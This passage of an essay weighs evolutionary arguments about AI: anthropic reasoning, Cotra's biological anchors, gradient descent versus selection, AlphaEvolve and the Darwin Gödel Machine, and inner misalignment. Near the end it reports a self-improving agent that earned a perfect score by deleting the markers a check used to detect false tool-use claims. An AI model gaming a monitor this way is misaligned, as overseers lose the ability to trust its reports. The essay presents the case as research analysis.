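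The first row shows the mistake the thousand philosophers make. The self-sampling assumption corrects it and leaves us as undecided as we were at the start. The self-indication assumption gives the same odds as the mistake, but for a different reason.

Philosophers haven't agreed on which rule is right, and both have consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose the hard theory says that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and all the other evidence favours that theory by a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a believer in self-indication should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the theory is false, because their own existence counts so strongly against it.

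Self-sampling also has odd results. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. By self-sampling, the odds are now 100 to 1 in favour of heads, because everyone would be in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent would be if it landed tails. The same reasoning applied to our place in human history leads to the Doomsday Argument, which concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than we thought, because otherwise we would be unusually early members of it.

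If intelligence evolves easily, other civilisations should have reached us or at least become visible, yet we see none. Self-indication favours explanations for this that leave room for many civilisations at our stage, such as that travel between stars is practically impossible or that civilisations almost always destroy themselves before they can spread. Anyone who uses self-indication to argue that intelligent machines are feasible should also accept this more pessimistic result.

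### Octopuses and crows

Under self-sampling, we can still learn from the history of life if we look at features that observers could have existed without. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. Suppose it evolves on either 1 per cent or all of the planets with observers, and we are undecided between the two. We would have existed without echolocating bats, so finding them on Earth favours the second theory by 100 to 1.

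Octopuses and crows evolved intelligence separately from humans, which biologists call convergent evolution. Our last common ancestor with the octopus lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The line that led to corvids, the family of crows and ravens, separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Our own ancestors had to become intelligent for us to be here to study the question, but crows and octopuses did not. Their intelligence therefore suggests that getting from a worm's nervous system to tool use is not exceptionally hard.

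All these cases could still depend on the same lucky event. All descendants of the wormlike ancestor inherited neurons from it, and the evolution of neurons may have been extremely unlikely. Some biologists now think that comb jellies evolved neurons separately, which would be evidence against this. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible in all its descendants. Eyes, for example, have evolved many times, but the animals that have them share light-sensitive proteins and some controlling genes that are older than any of the eyes.

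Crows also fall well short of people, and their kind of intelligence may not extend any further. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to a chess program, which beats people at chess but can't be turned into a general thinker. No other surviving species has reached our level, but that would probably be true even if the last step to human intelligence were easy, because the first species to get there may prevent others from doing so. All the other hominids are gone, and people have taken over the way of life that any rival toolmaker would have needed.

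### What the timing shows

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter drew a gloomier conclusion from how long evolution took, arguing that intelligence usually fails to arise before a planet becomes uninhabitable. Human intelligence appeared after roughly 4.4 billion of the 5.5 billion years for which the Earth will probably be habitable. If intelligence typically arose much faster than that, we would expect to find ourselves earlier in the Earth's history. If it typically took far longer than planets stay habitable, the few successes would occur at various times within their planets' habitable periods, and some would be late, like ours. A typical time close to a planet's habitable lifetime would be a coincidence, because the evolution of brains has nothing to do with the ageing of stars.

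His model also limits how this could happen. Suppose that evolution had to get through *n* "hard steps" in order, where a hard step is one that would take longer on average than the planet has. Among the planets that succeed before the deadline $t_0$, the share that have already succeeded by an earlier time $t$ is about

$$\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{n}$$

The fraction in brackets is 0.8 for the Earth. With three hard steps, 51 per cent of successful planets would be as early as ours. That share falls to 21 per cent with seven steps, about 1 per cent with twenty, and about one in 70,000 with fifty. So a few hard steps fit the evidence well, but dozens do not.

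We can learn almost nothing from the timing of evolutionary steps about how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson explained this by imagining people who each have one hour to pick a row of locks by trial and error. If we look only at those who opened every lock, they will have spent about as long on a lock that takes 100 hours on average as on one that takes a million years, because they had to open them all within the hour.

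Where the hard steps occurred matters a great deal to engineers. If the origin of life was a hard step, they can ignore it. Under the model, it is unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The evidence from octopuses and crows also makes hard steps less likely between the first nervous systems and tool use. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the argument from evolution has strong support under the self-indication assumption and mixed, perhaps moderate, support under the self-sampling assumption. That seems fair, although a single hard step between a crow's brain and ours would be enough to defeat the argument.

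### Cotra's evolution anchor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when people would be able to afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She couldn't observe how much computation this would take, so she based her guesses on biological quantities, which she called anchors, including the amount of computation performed by evolution.

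| Anchor | What it assumes | Median estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A thousand times the computation of one brain up to the age of about 32 | 10²⁷ |
| Neural network, short tasks | A roughly brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting about half a minute | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same brain-sized network, with tasks lasting about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
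| Neural network, long tasks | The same again, with tasks lasting about a year | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

These are estimates for the methods of 2020. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list the three factors behind the last row:

$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP per second per animal} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

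The first factor is the billion years or so since neurons appeared (about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds before rounding, which hardly matters here). The other two describe nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that Cotra treated them as the average animal. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes a passage in which Cotra checks this against humans. Seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each total 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, slightly less than the nematodes' 10²⁵, and humans did not exist for nearly all of the billion years.

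Shulman and Bostrom's low estimate is a speed of 10³⁴ FLOP per second, which over a year comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to Cotra's estimate of the total. This agreement is some evidence that the arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support the assumptions, since both methods count only the computation inside nervous systems.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 per cent. Ahuja and Schmidt call it a "soft upper bound" because it assumes that human methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, in which case people shouldn't need more computation than evolution did. However, they might need more for two reasons.

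The first, which Sempere raised, is that animals evolved in a real world with weather, food and predators, whereas a computer has to simulate one. Ahuja and Schmidt report his estimate that this would add between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or perhaps more, which leaves the total at about 10⁴¹. But another critic's simulation of the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Cotra's third factor helps explain why the answers differ so much. It allows each worm only 10,000 operations a second, far fewer than even a crude video game uses. If simulating each worm's surroundings took 10 billion operations a second, the total would rise to 10⁴⁷.

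Shulman and Bostrom doubted that a realistic world would be necessary, and thought that abstract problems designed to reward reasoning might work better. They may well be right. But Ahuja and Schmidt, who spent about fifteen hours trying to work out how simple a simulated world could be and still produce intelligence, noticed that once someone has to guess this, the anchor is no longer based on what evolution actually took.

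The second reason is luck. If intelligence arises on one in a million planets with life, engineers who re-ran evolution would need about a million Earths to expect one success, which would again take 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt cite the forecaster Ege Erdil for an adjustment of up to this size. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, intelligence arises on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and no computer could ever do enough computation. The evolution anchor is therefore an upper bound only if intelligence wasn't too hard to evolve, and observer selection effects put that premise in doubt.

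### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky objected to using biology to predict when AI will arrive. His 2021 essay, mostly an imaginary dialogue, opens with Moravec in 1988. Moravec had estimated from the retina that a brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but the human-level AI that Moravec had predicted for 2010 did not arrive.

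According to Yudkowsky, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the first but almost no information about the other two. If *C*(*k*) is the computation required by builders who know an amount *k*, then we can learn at most about *C*(0), the computation required by a builder who knows nothing, from evolution. Engineers in 2030 will want to know *C*(*k*) for what they know then. It should be lower, but we can't infer from biology how much lower.

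He was also sure that the human brain isn't the most efficient way to produce human-level thought. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain relies on an enormous number of slow steps in parallel, while a chip can perform billions of sequential steps a second. He estimated that the brain also uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation.

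Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that Cotra's figures are a soft upper bound, and gave it to an imaginary Open Philanthropy. He concedes that there is some justice in it, but maintains that we can then learn very little from the estimate about when AI will arrive. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, also saw the method as a way to set a bound, though he valued it more. He defended it in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. A bound is useful if it shows that AI isn't centuries away. But showing this also requires a forecast of how fast computing power will grow, and the blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the conclusion depended entirely on this forecast. If computing power keeps growing exponentially, there will eventually be enough for anything, including a re-run of animal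 evolution.

Five years after Yudkowsky's essay, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He finds that Cotra's central forecast of the early 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. She predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation fairly well. Her largest error was about algorithms. She expected the computation needed for a given result to shrink by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch AI estimates a factor of 3. She had warned that she had studied this part of the model least. With Epoch's figures, a later version of the model gives a date of 2030.

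The outcome partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky had said that ignorance of the second factor, knowledge, could ruin the forecast, and an error about that factor caused most of the forecast's inaccuracy. But he had also expected a change of method that no steady trend could capture, and Alexander finds none so far. Progress in knowledge turned out to be measurable, though Cotra had measured it badly. The evolution anchor hardly affected the forecast, which according to Alexander barely changes if every anchor is removed except a human-sized brain with tasks of hours to days.

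### What smaller training runs show about the upper bound

As of September 2025, the largest training run in Epoch's estimates had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger. If training runs have kept growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, the rate Alexander reports, the largest in October 2026 would be about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the anchor would still be 50 trillion times larger.

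The anchor assumes the algorithms of 2020, so a fairer comparison allows for improvements since then. Six years of threefold annual improvement make each operation worth about 700 operations in 2020. That raises the 2026 figure to the equivalent of about 1.5 × 10³⁰ operations in 2020, which is still 70 billion times too small. If hardware and algorithms together kept improving at their recent rate of 10.7 times a year, they would close the gap in about ten and a half years. But training runs would then need more than 600,000 times as much computation as today, and nobody has shown how the industry could supply that much.

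These smaller runs have been enough to train machines that solve research-level mathematics. Even if GPT-6 Astra took a hundred times as much computation as Epoch's largest run of 2025, the evolution anchor would still be two trillion times larger. The lifetime anchor is much closer. Cotra put one brain's computation up to the age of 32 at 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 2025 run used about 500 lifetimes' worth, and the anchor allows for a thousand. She doubted that so little computation would be enough for a transformative model, and she may have been right, because no model has yet had an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. But models have gained their current abilities with computation near the bottom of her range.

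Success with less computation can show that an upper bound is loose, but can't refute it. For mathematics or programming, this bound is too loose to be useful in practice. Someone who had planned for 10⁴¹ FLOP would have expected machines with these abilities many decades later than they came. The bound is still informative about abilities that machines lack, but only to the extent that these resemble what evolution was selecting for and that evolution wasn't very lucky.

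Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including books and programs, and evolution had to produce the writers first. The models therefore benefit indirectly from part of the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the comparison does not show that today's training methods are trillions of times more efficient than natural selection. Programs that learned Go from only the rules and games against themselves allow a cleaner comparison. They became far better than any person with a tiny fraction of the anchor's computation, although Go is a much smaller problem than surviving as an animal.

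Engineers have got steadily better results by training larger networks, which is a kind of evidence that evolution can't provide. We were bound to find intelligence in our own ancestry, however unlikely it was, but we weren't bound to find this progress. It would be very surprising if workable designs for intelligence were as rare as the hard case supposes, with no smooth path leading to them. The progress therefore counts against the hard case, whether we assume self-sampling or self-indication. The evidence is weaker than it would be if the models had learned without human writing, because text by intelligent authors may provide a smooth path where nature had none.

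## How natural selection differs from designing and training machines

Training a language model involves very little selection. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of a neural network affects the next. Engineers set the weights by gradient descent, which changes each one in the direction that reduces a measured error. Like natural selection, gradient descent works in small steps and has no foresight, but it uses much more information from each trial.

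### One small problem, two methods

Suppose a model predicts a café bill by multiplying the number of coffees by one weight, $w_1$, and the number of biscuits by another, $w_2$. It has two bills to learn from: £3 for one coffee, and £1 for one biscuit. Its error, the sum of the squared mistakes, is

$$E = (w_1 - 3)^2 + (w_2 - 1)^2$$

Both weights start at 0, so the error starts at 10. Selection makes copies with random changes, tests each one, and keeps the best.

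| Variant | Coffee weight | Biscuit weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1 | 10.25 |
| B | −1 | 0.5 | 16.25 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 4.25 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.5 | 14.5 |

Variant C survives and has offspring. Suppose the best offspring has weights of 2 and 0, with an error of 2. Its biscuit weight is worse than its parent's, but it wins because its coffee weight has improved by more. Selection acts on the whole variant, so a harmful change can spread along with a helpful one.

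Gradient descent makes no variants. It uses the formula for the error to calculate how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, and then moves both weights at once:

$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1 - \eta \cdot 2(w_1 - 3), \qquad w_2 \leftarrow w_2 - \eta \cdot 2(w_2 - 1)$$

Here η is the step size. If η is 0.25, the first step takes the weights to 1.5 and 0.5, with an error of 2.5. The second takes them to 2.25 and 0.75, with an error of 0.625. The coffee weight moved three times as far as the biscuit weight because it was three times as far off.

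With two weights the difference is modest, but it grows with the number of weights. Take the same kind of problem with *n* weights, and a method that tries one random variant at a time and keeps it if it is better. Even with the best possible size of change, this method needs about 3.4*n* trials to halve its distance from the answer, because in a space with many dimensions nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the right one. Gradient descent halves the distance in one step however many weights there are, and calculating that step costs only about as much as running the model three times. For a billion weights, the comparison is 3.4 billion trials against one step. (Real networks are much less tidy than this, and a sexual population does better than one variant at a time.)

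The two methods still tend to move in the same direction. In 2021 the physicist Stephen Whitelam and his colleagues showed that if mutations are small enough, selecting among mutated networks is equivalent, on average, to gradient descent with added noise. So the methods differ mainly in how much work each step takes.

Selection has the advantage that it only has to compare results, whereas gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly as the weights change. Engineers cannot calculate a gradient for a line of computer code, since half a line usually means nothing, but they can run two programs and keep the faster one. Gradient descent can also stall on a plateau, where the error hardly changes in any direction. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) gives this as a reason why engineers use far more weights than a task seems to need, since the extra ones provide more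 ways off the plateau.

### Who chooses the target

In the café example, a programmer chose to have the model predict bills and to measure its failure by squared mistakes, but nobody made such choices for wolves. In *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Zare (2026) sees this as evolution's great advantage. Any measure of error that programmers can write down is only a stand-in for what they want, and a good optimiser will exploit the difference. For example, a language model learns to predict the next word, which isn't the same as learning to tell the truth. Zare therefore proposes dropping objectives and letting programs compete for a limited supply of energy inside a computer.

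There is some evidence that selecting for an objective can make it harder to reach. In 2011 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved programs to find their way through mazes with many dead ends near the exit. Programs selected for getting close to the exit often got stuck in the dead ends, while programs selected only for going somewhere new reached the exit more often. This is the problem of local peaks again, because a program in a dead end had to move away from the exit before it could reach it.

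But Zare's design uses an equation to determine how programs earn energy, and he concedes that this is a designed criterion for selection. Programs that found a useless way to earn energy would thrive, and their designer would be as disappointed as one who had set an explicit objective. Removing the objective removes the gap between target and intention only if the designer has no intentions for the result, and people who build machines usually have some.

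### Why genes can't list a brain's connections

The three billion letters of the human genome can store 750 megabytes. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. Even if every letter of the genome described the brain, there would be only one bit for every 17,000 connections. That is too little to specify each connection, so genes specify rules for growing a brain and for changing its connections in response to experience.

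Training a network has no such bottleneck. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up a terabyte, about 1,300 times as much as the genome, and gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. Evolution affects the connections in a brain only indirectly, by changing the genes that build it. What the brain then learns is lost at death unless its owner has taught it to somebody.

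A small genome can still supply a great deal. A short rule can produce a large repeated structure, and many spiders can build a web without having seen one. But most of the detail in a human brain has to come from outside the genes, much of it from learning.

### How learning can guide selection

In 1987 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan ran a simulation to test whether learning could speed up evolution. Each of their 1,000 organisms had a network with 20 possible connections and a gene for each connection. A gene could set its connection correctly, set it wrongly, or leave it undecided. Only one of the roughly one million possible networks was useful, and a network with 19 correct connections was no better than one with none.

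At the start, half of the genes were undecided, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. During its life each organism had 1,000 tries at setting its undecided connections at random, and stopped if it hit on the right network. Its chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

$$1 + \frac{19\,n}{1000}$$

where *n* is the number of tries it had left. Offspring inherited a mixture of their parents' genes but nothing that their parents had learned.

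Without learning, a population of 1,000 would need about a thousand generations to produce the right network by chance, and the organism that had it would almost certainly not pass it on, because its genes would mix with a mate's. Learning changes this, and the table, calculated from the formula, shows how an organism with no wrong genes fares.

| Undecided genes | Chance of finding the network | Average score |
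|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | 100% | 20.0 |

Without learning, the fitness landscape is a flat plain with one genotype on a spike. Learning surrounds the spike with a slope that selection can climb, because an organism whose genes are nearly right will probably learn the rest. About one in 1,800 of the starting organisms should succeed, so a population of 1,000 usually produces a success within the first few generations. In Hinton and Nowlan's run, the wrong genes had almost vanished after about twenty generations. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested in 1896 that learning could guide evolution in this way, and biologists now call this the Baldwin effect.

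Nearly half the genes were still undecided at the end. This is partly because going from five undecided genes to none raises the score by only 3 per cent, as the table shows. Inman Harvey, who later studied the same model, also attributed it to chance, because the first successful learners' undecided genes spread through the population along with their good ones.

In the simulation, learning lets an organism try another setting without growing another body. It doesn't reduce the number of tries, which can reach a million per generation. The simulated organisms also know when they have found the right network. A real animal needs some inherited signal, such as the pleasure of a sweet taste, to recognise that it has done something worth repeating.

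### Whether training resembles evolution or growing up

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes discussed this two-level arrangement in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities.) When a program learns to play Pac-Man, an inner algorithm turns pixels into moves, and an outer algorithm edits the inner one to make it play better. In human evolution, the inner algorithm is the brain's and the outer one is natural selection. But the brain's algorithm also learns, so training a machine could be compared either to natural selection or to the brain's own learning.

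| In nature | If training is like growing up | If training is like evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Selection shapes the genes | Programmers write the learning algorithm | Gradient descent sets the weights |
| An animal learns during its life | Gradient descent sets the weights | The model picks things up during a conversation |

Byrnes expects the middle column to better describe how people will build AGI, mainly because an automatic search for a learning algorithm has to do a whole training run to test each candidate. If a run takes a month, testing a million candidates one after another takes about 83,000 years. Programmers are good at designing algorithms, so they will probably design the learning algorithm too.

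Language models don't fit either column neatly. Gradient descent changes their weights directly, example by example, which is much closer to how a brain learns than to how a gene pool changes. But they start from random weights and are trained on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps a hundred million before adolescence, so their training also has to supply much of what a child gets from evolution. They can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation, which fits the right-hand column, though Erden points out that this leaves their weights unchanged. People keep old skills when they learn new ones, but he describes how a network trained on a second task tends to lose its ability at the first unless engineers keep mixing in the old examples.

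If we use the middle column, the counterpart of natural selection is the work of programmers, which took decades rather than a billion years, so we can't infer how long training will take from how slow selection was. The evolution anchor then matters less for forecasts than the amount of computation in a single lifetime.

The choice also affects an argument about sudden jumps. Human brains changed little over the last 50,000 years while human abilities grew enormously, and some writers expect a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, in which something produced by training starts to improve much faster than training could improve it. Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, rejected this in 2023 in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, arguing that the human jump had a cause specific to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, nearly everything that animals learned died with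 them. Then people began to pass on what they had learned, through speech and later writing, and knowledge accumulated at the speed of learning instead of the speed of selection. Gradient descent already keeps what is learned from one step to the next, so AI would not get the same jump by starting to accumulate knowledge.

Critics reply that other animals also teach their young, so the bottleneck was never as complete as claimed, and that explaining one jump doesn't rule out others with different causes. Pope seems right that training lacks this particular bottleneck. But models lose most of what they pick up in a conversation when it ends. If engineers find an efficient way to keep it, they will remove a smaller version of the same obstacle, and it would not be surprising if progress sped up somewhat.

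### Selection with intelligent mutations

In nature mutations are blind, but engineers who use selection don't have to accept that. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe, uses language models to propose the changes and selection to decide which of them to keep. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator that can score any program automatically. The system then repeats a loop:

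1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with some other good programs for inspiration.
2. It shows them to a language model, with their scores, and asks for an improvement.
3. It applies the model's changes to make a new program.
4. It runs the new program and scores it.
5. It stores promising programs in the database.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied the system to many more problems, describes the evaluator as a fitness function and the loop as mimicking natural selection. The mutations, however, differ from nature's because the language model can read the code, work out what is wrong with it, and change several interdependent parts at once. Natural selection works on undirected mutations, so it usually has to assemble such combinations one part at a time.

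AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years nobody found a general method with fewer that also worked for blocks within larger matrices, except in a special arithmetic with only two numbers. AlphaEvolve's method works for matrices of complex numbers (which involve the square root of −1). Applying it repeatedly to blocks within blocks increases the saving, which reaches about 10 per cent for a matrix with 1,024 rows.

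AlphaEvolve found the method with 48 multiplications by rewriting a program that searches for such methods. Novikov and colleagues gave it a standard version of the program, which searches by gradient descent. The evaluator scored each new version by the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts. After 15 mutations, the program had a new way of choosing its starting values, noise to help it escape from dead ends, and a penalty that pushed its answers towards whole and half numbers. So selection improved a program that used gradient descent, and the mutations came from a language model trained by gradient descent.

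Mathematicians soon improved on the result. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) uses a symmetry in the method to remove the complex numbers, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a version that loses less accuracy.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent, often by a small margin. In 11 dimensions, for instance, it fitted 593 spheres around a central one, where the record had been 592.

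To test whether selection still mattered, DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve's language model the same starting program every time, so that improvements could not accumulate. The results were clearly worse on both the matrix and sphere problems. The matrix results were also worse when a single small language model proposed all the changes, so both selection and intelligent variation contributed. Better mutations probably also reduce the number of trials needed. DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, used smaller language models and needed millions of proposals, whereas AlphaEvolve needed thousands, though the two systems differ in other ways.

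People still choose the target, and this can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid answers. The system can also only work on problems where a computer can score the answers, which excludes, for example, experiments that must be done by hand.

One of AlphaEvolve's results bears on whether machines can speed up their own development. AlphaEvolve uses the language model Gemini, and it made a piece of code used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. This feedback loop is real but weak, since halving the training time would take 69 such improvements, each saving a further 1 per cent.

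### A program that rewrites itself

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Nobody can prove this about realistic programs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts from a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The agent edits its own code to produce a child, the researchers' software tests the child on programming tasks, and any child that can still edit code joins an archive of possible parents.

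The archive is kinder to weak agents than nature is to weak animals. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

where α is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50 per cent of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 40 per cent but has no children gets 0.27, so it is more likely to be chosen. The purpose is to avoid getting stuck on a local peak. The ancestors of the best agent in the main run include two that scored below their own parents.

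After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The researchers also tested versions with one component missing or changed on a smaller sample of Polyglot tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
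|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the latest agent (no archive) | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits (no self-improvement) | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive made the most difference. Without it, the system hardly improved on SWE-bench and didn't improve at all on Polyglot. Letting improved agents make the edits added about ten percentage points, which is modest evidence that the system became better at improving itself. The differences could partly be luck, since the researchers don't report repeated runs of each version, and a SWE-bench run takes two weeks. They did run the full system three times on Polyglot and got similar scores.

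The agents learned sensible, ordinary techniques, such as editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and making several attempts and picking the best. These changes also helped other language models on SWE-bench, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19 to 59.5 per cent. On Polyglot, though, the agent evolved with one model raised the scores of two others by only about one point each, so Zhang and colleagues overstate those gains when they call them general. Newer language models have since passed 50 per cent on SWE-bench with simple tools, so the comparisons between versions are now more interesting than the scores.

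The term "self-improving" also needs qualifying, because neither the language model inside the agent nor the rule for choosing parents ever changed. Later systems relax some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 successor that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descent is, and so adds a little of the foresight that natural selection lacks. The method is also spreading. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a freely available system similar to AlphaEvolve, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

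### Selected for one thing, wanting another

Some writers use evolution to argue about what machines will want, rather than what they will be able to do. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four colleagues did so in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which warned that training might produce a system whose own goal differs from the one it was trained on. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the analogy central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

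1. Selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants.
2. The people it produced mostly want other things, as their use of contraception and artificial sweeteners shows.
3. Training also keeps whatever scores well, for whatever reason it does so.
4. So a trained machine may want something other than what its makers trained it for, and the difference may not show until it has new options.

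*The Evolution Argument Sucks* correctly objects that evolution has no goals for people to betray, but it also shows how to restate the argument without goals, by comparing fitness to the error that training reduces. The comparison is loose because selection doesn't reliably raise mean fitness, whereas engineers can watch the training error fall.

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI, made a subtler version of the objection in 2023. He argued that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't itself what selection favours. Selection favoured particular traits, such as a taste for sugar, which people still have. On this view, people who eat sweets are doing what selection shaped them to do. Sotala's description of selection is accurate, but it doesn't remove the worry, because gradient descent also reinforces particular habits that happened to reduce the error. The original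 argument was about whether those habits will still suit the designers when circumstances change.

Pope replies that the argument compares training with the wrong process. Ice cream didn't exist in the ancestral environment, so nobody evolved a desire for it. People learn to want it within their lifetimes, after eating it and finding it rewarding. The equivalent in a machine would be to reward it for doing something and then find that it wants to do it again, which designers can avoid by being careful about what they reward. Pope adds that evolution is a single example, whereas billions of people have acquired their values by learning. His reply is strong if training resembles growing up, and on this point it mostly does. But the comparison with growing up isn't entirely reassuring, because some children whose parents reward honesty learn instead not to get caught lying.

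Experiments on machines are better evidence than either analogy. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and his colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. The mistake became much rarer when they put the coin somewhere else in even a small share of the training levels. This supports Pope's view that designers can do something about such failures, at least when they have thought of them in advance.

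The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a related failure that also required little intelligence. Its makers tried using it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tools, and scored agents by checking their logs for such claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect them. Here, selection favoured an agent that exploited a faulty score, whereas the coin-collector had learned the wrong lesson from an accurate one.

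The argument about goals is independent of the argument about ability. Someone can think that evolution's success makes intelligent machines likely and still expect them to want what their makers intended, or think the reverse. Kurzweil's ranking of evolution, people and machines doesn't help with the question of goals, since even a process with an IQ of a million could select for one thing and produce creatures that want another.
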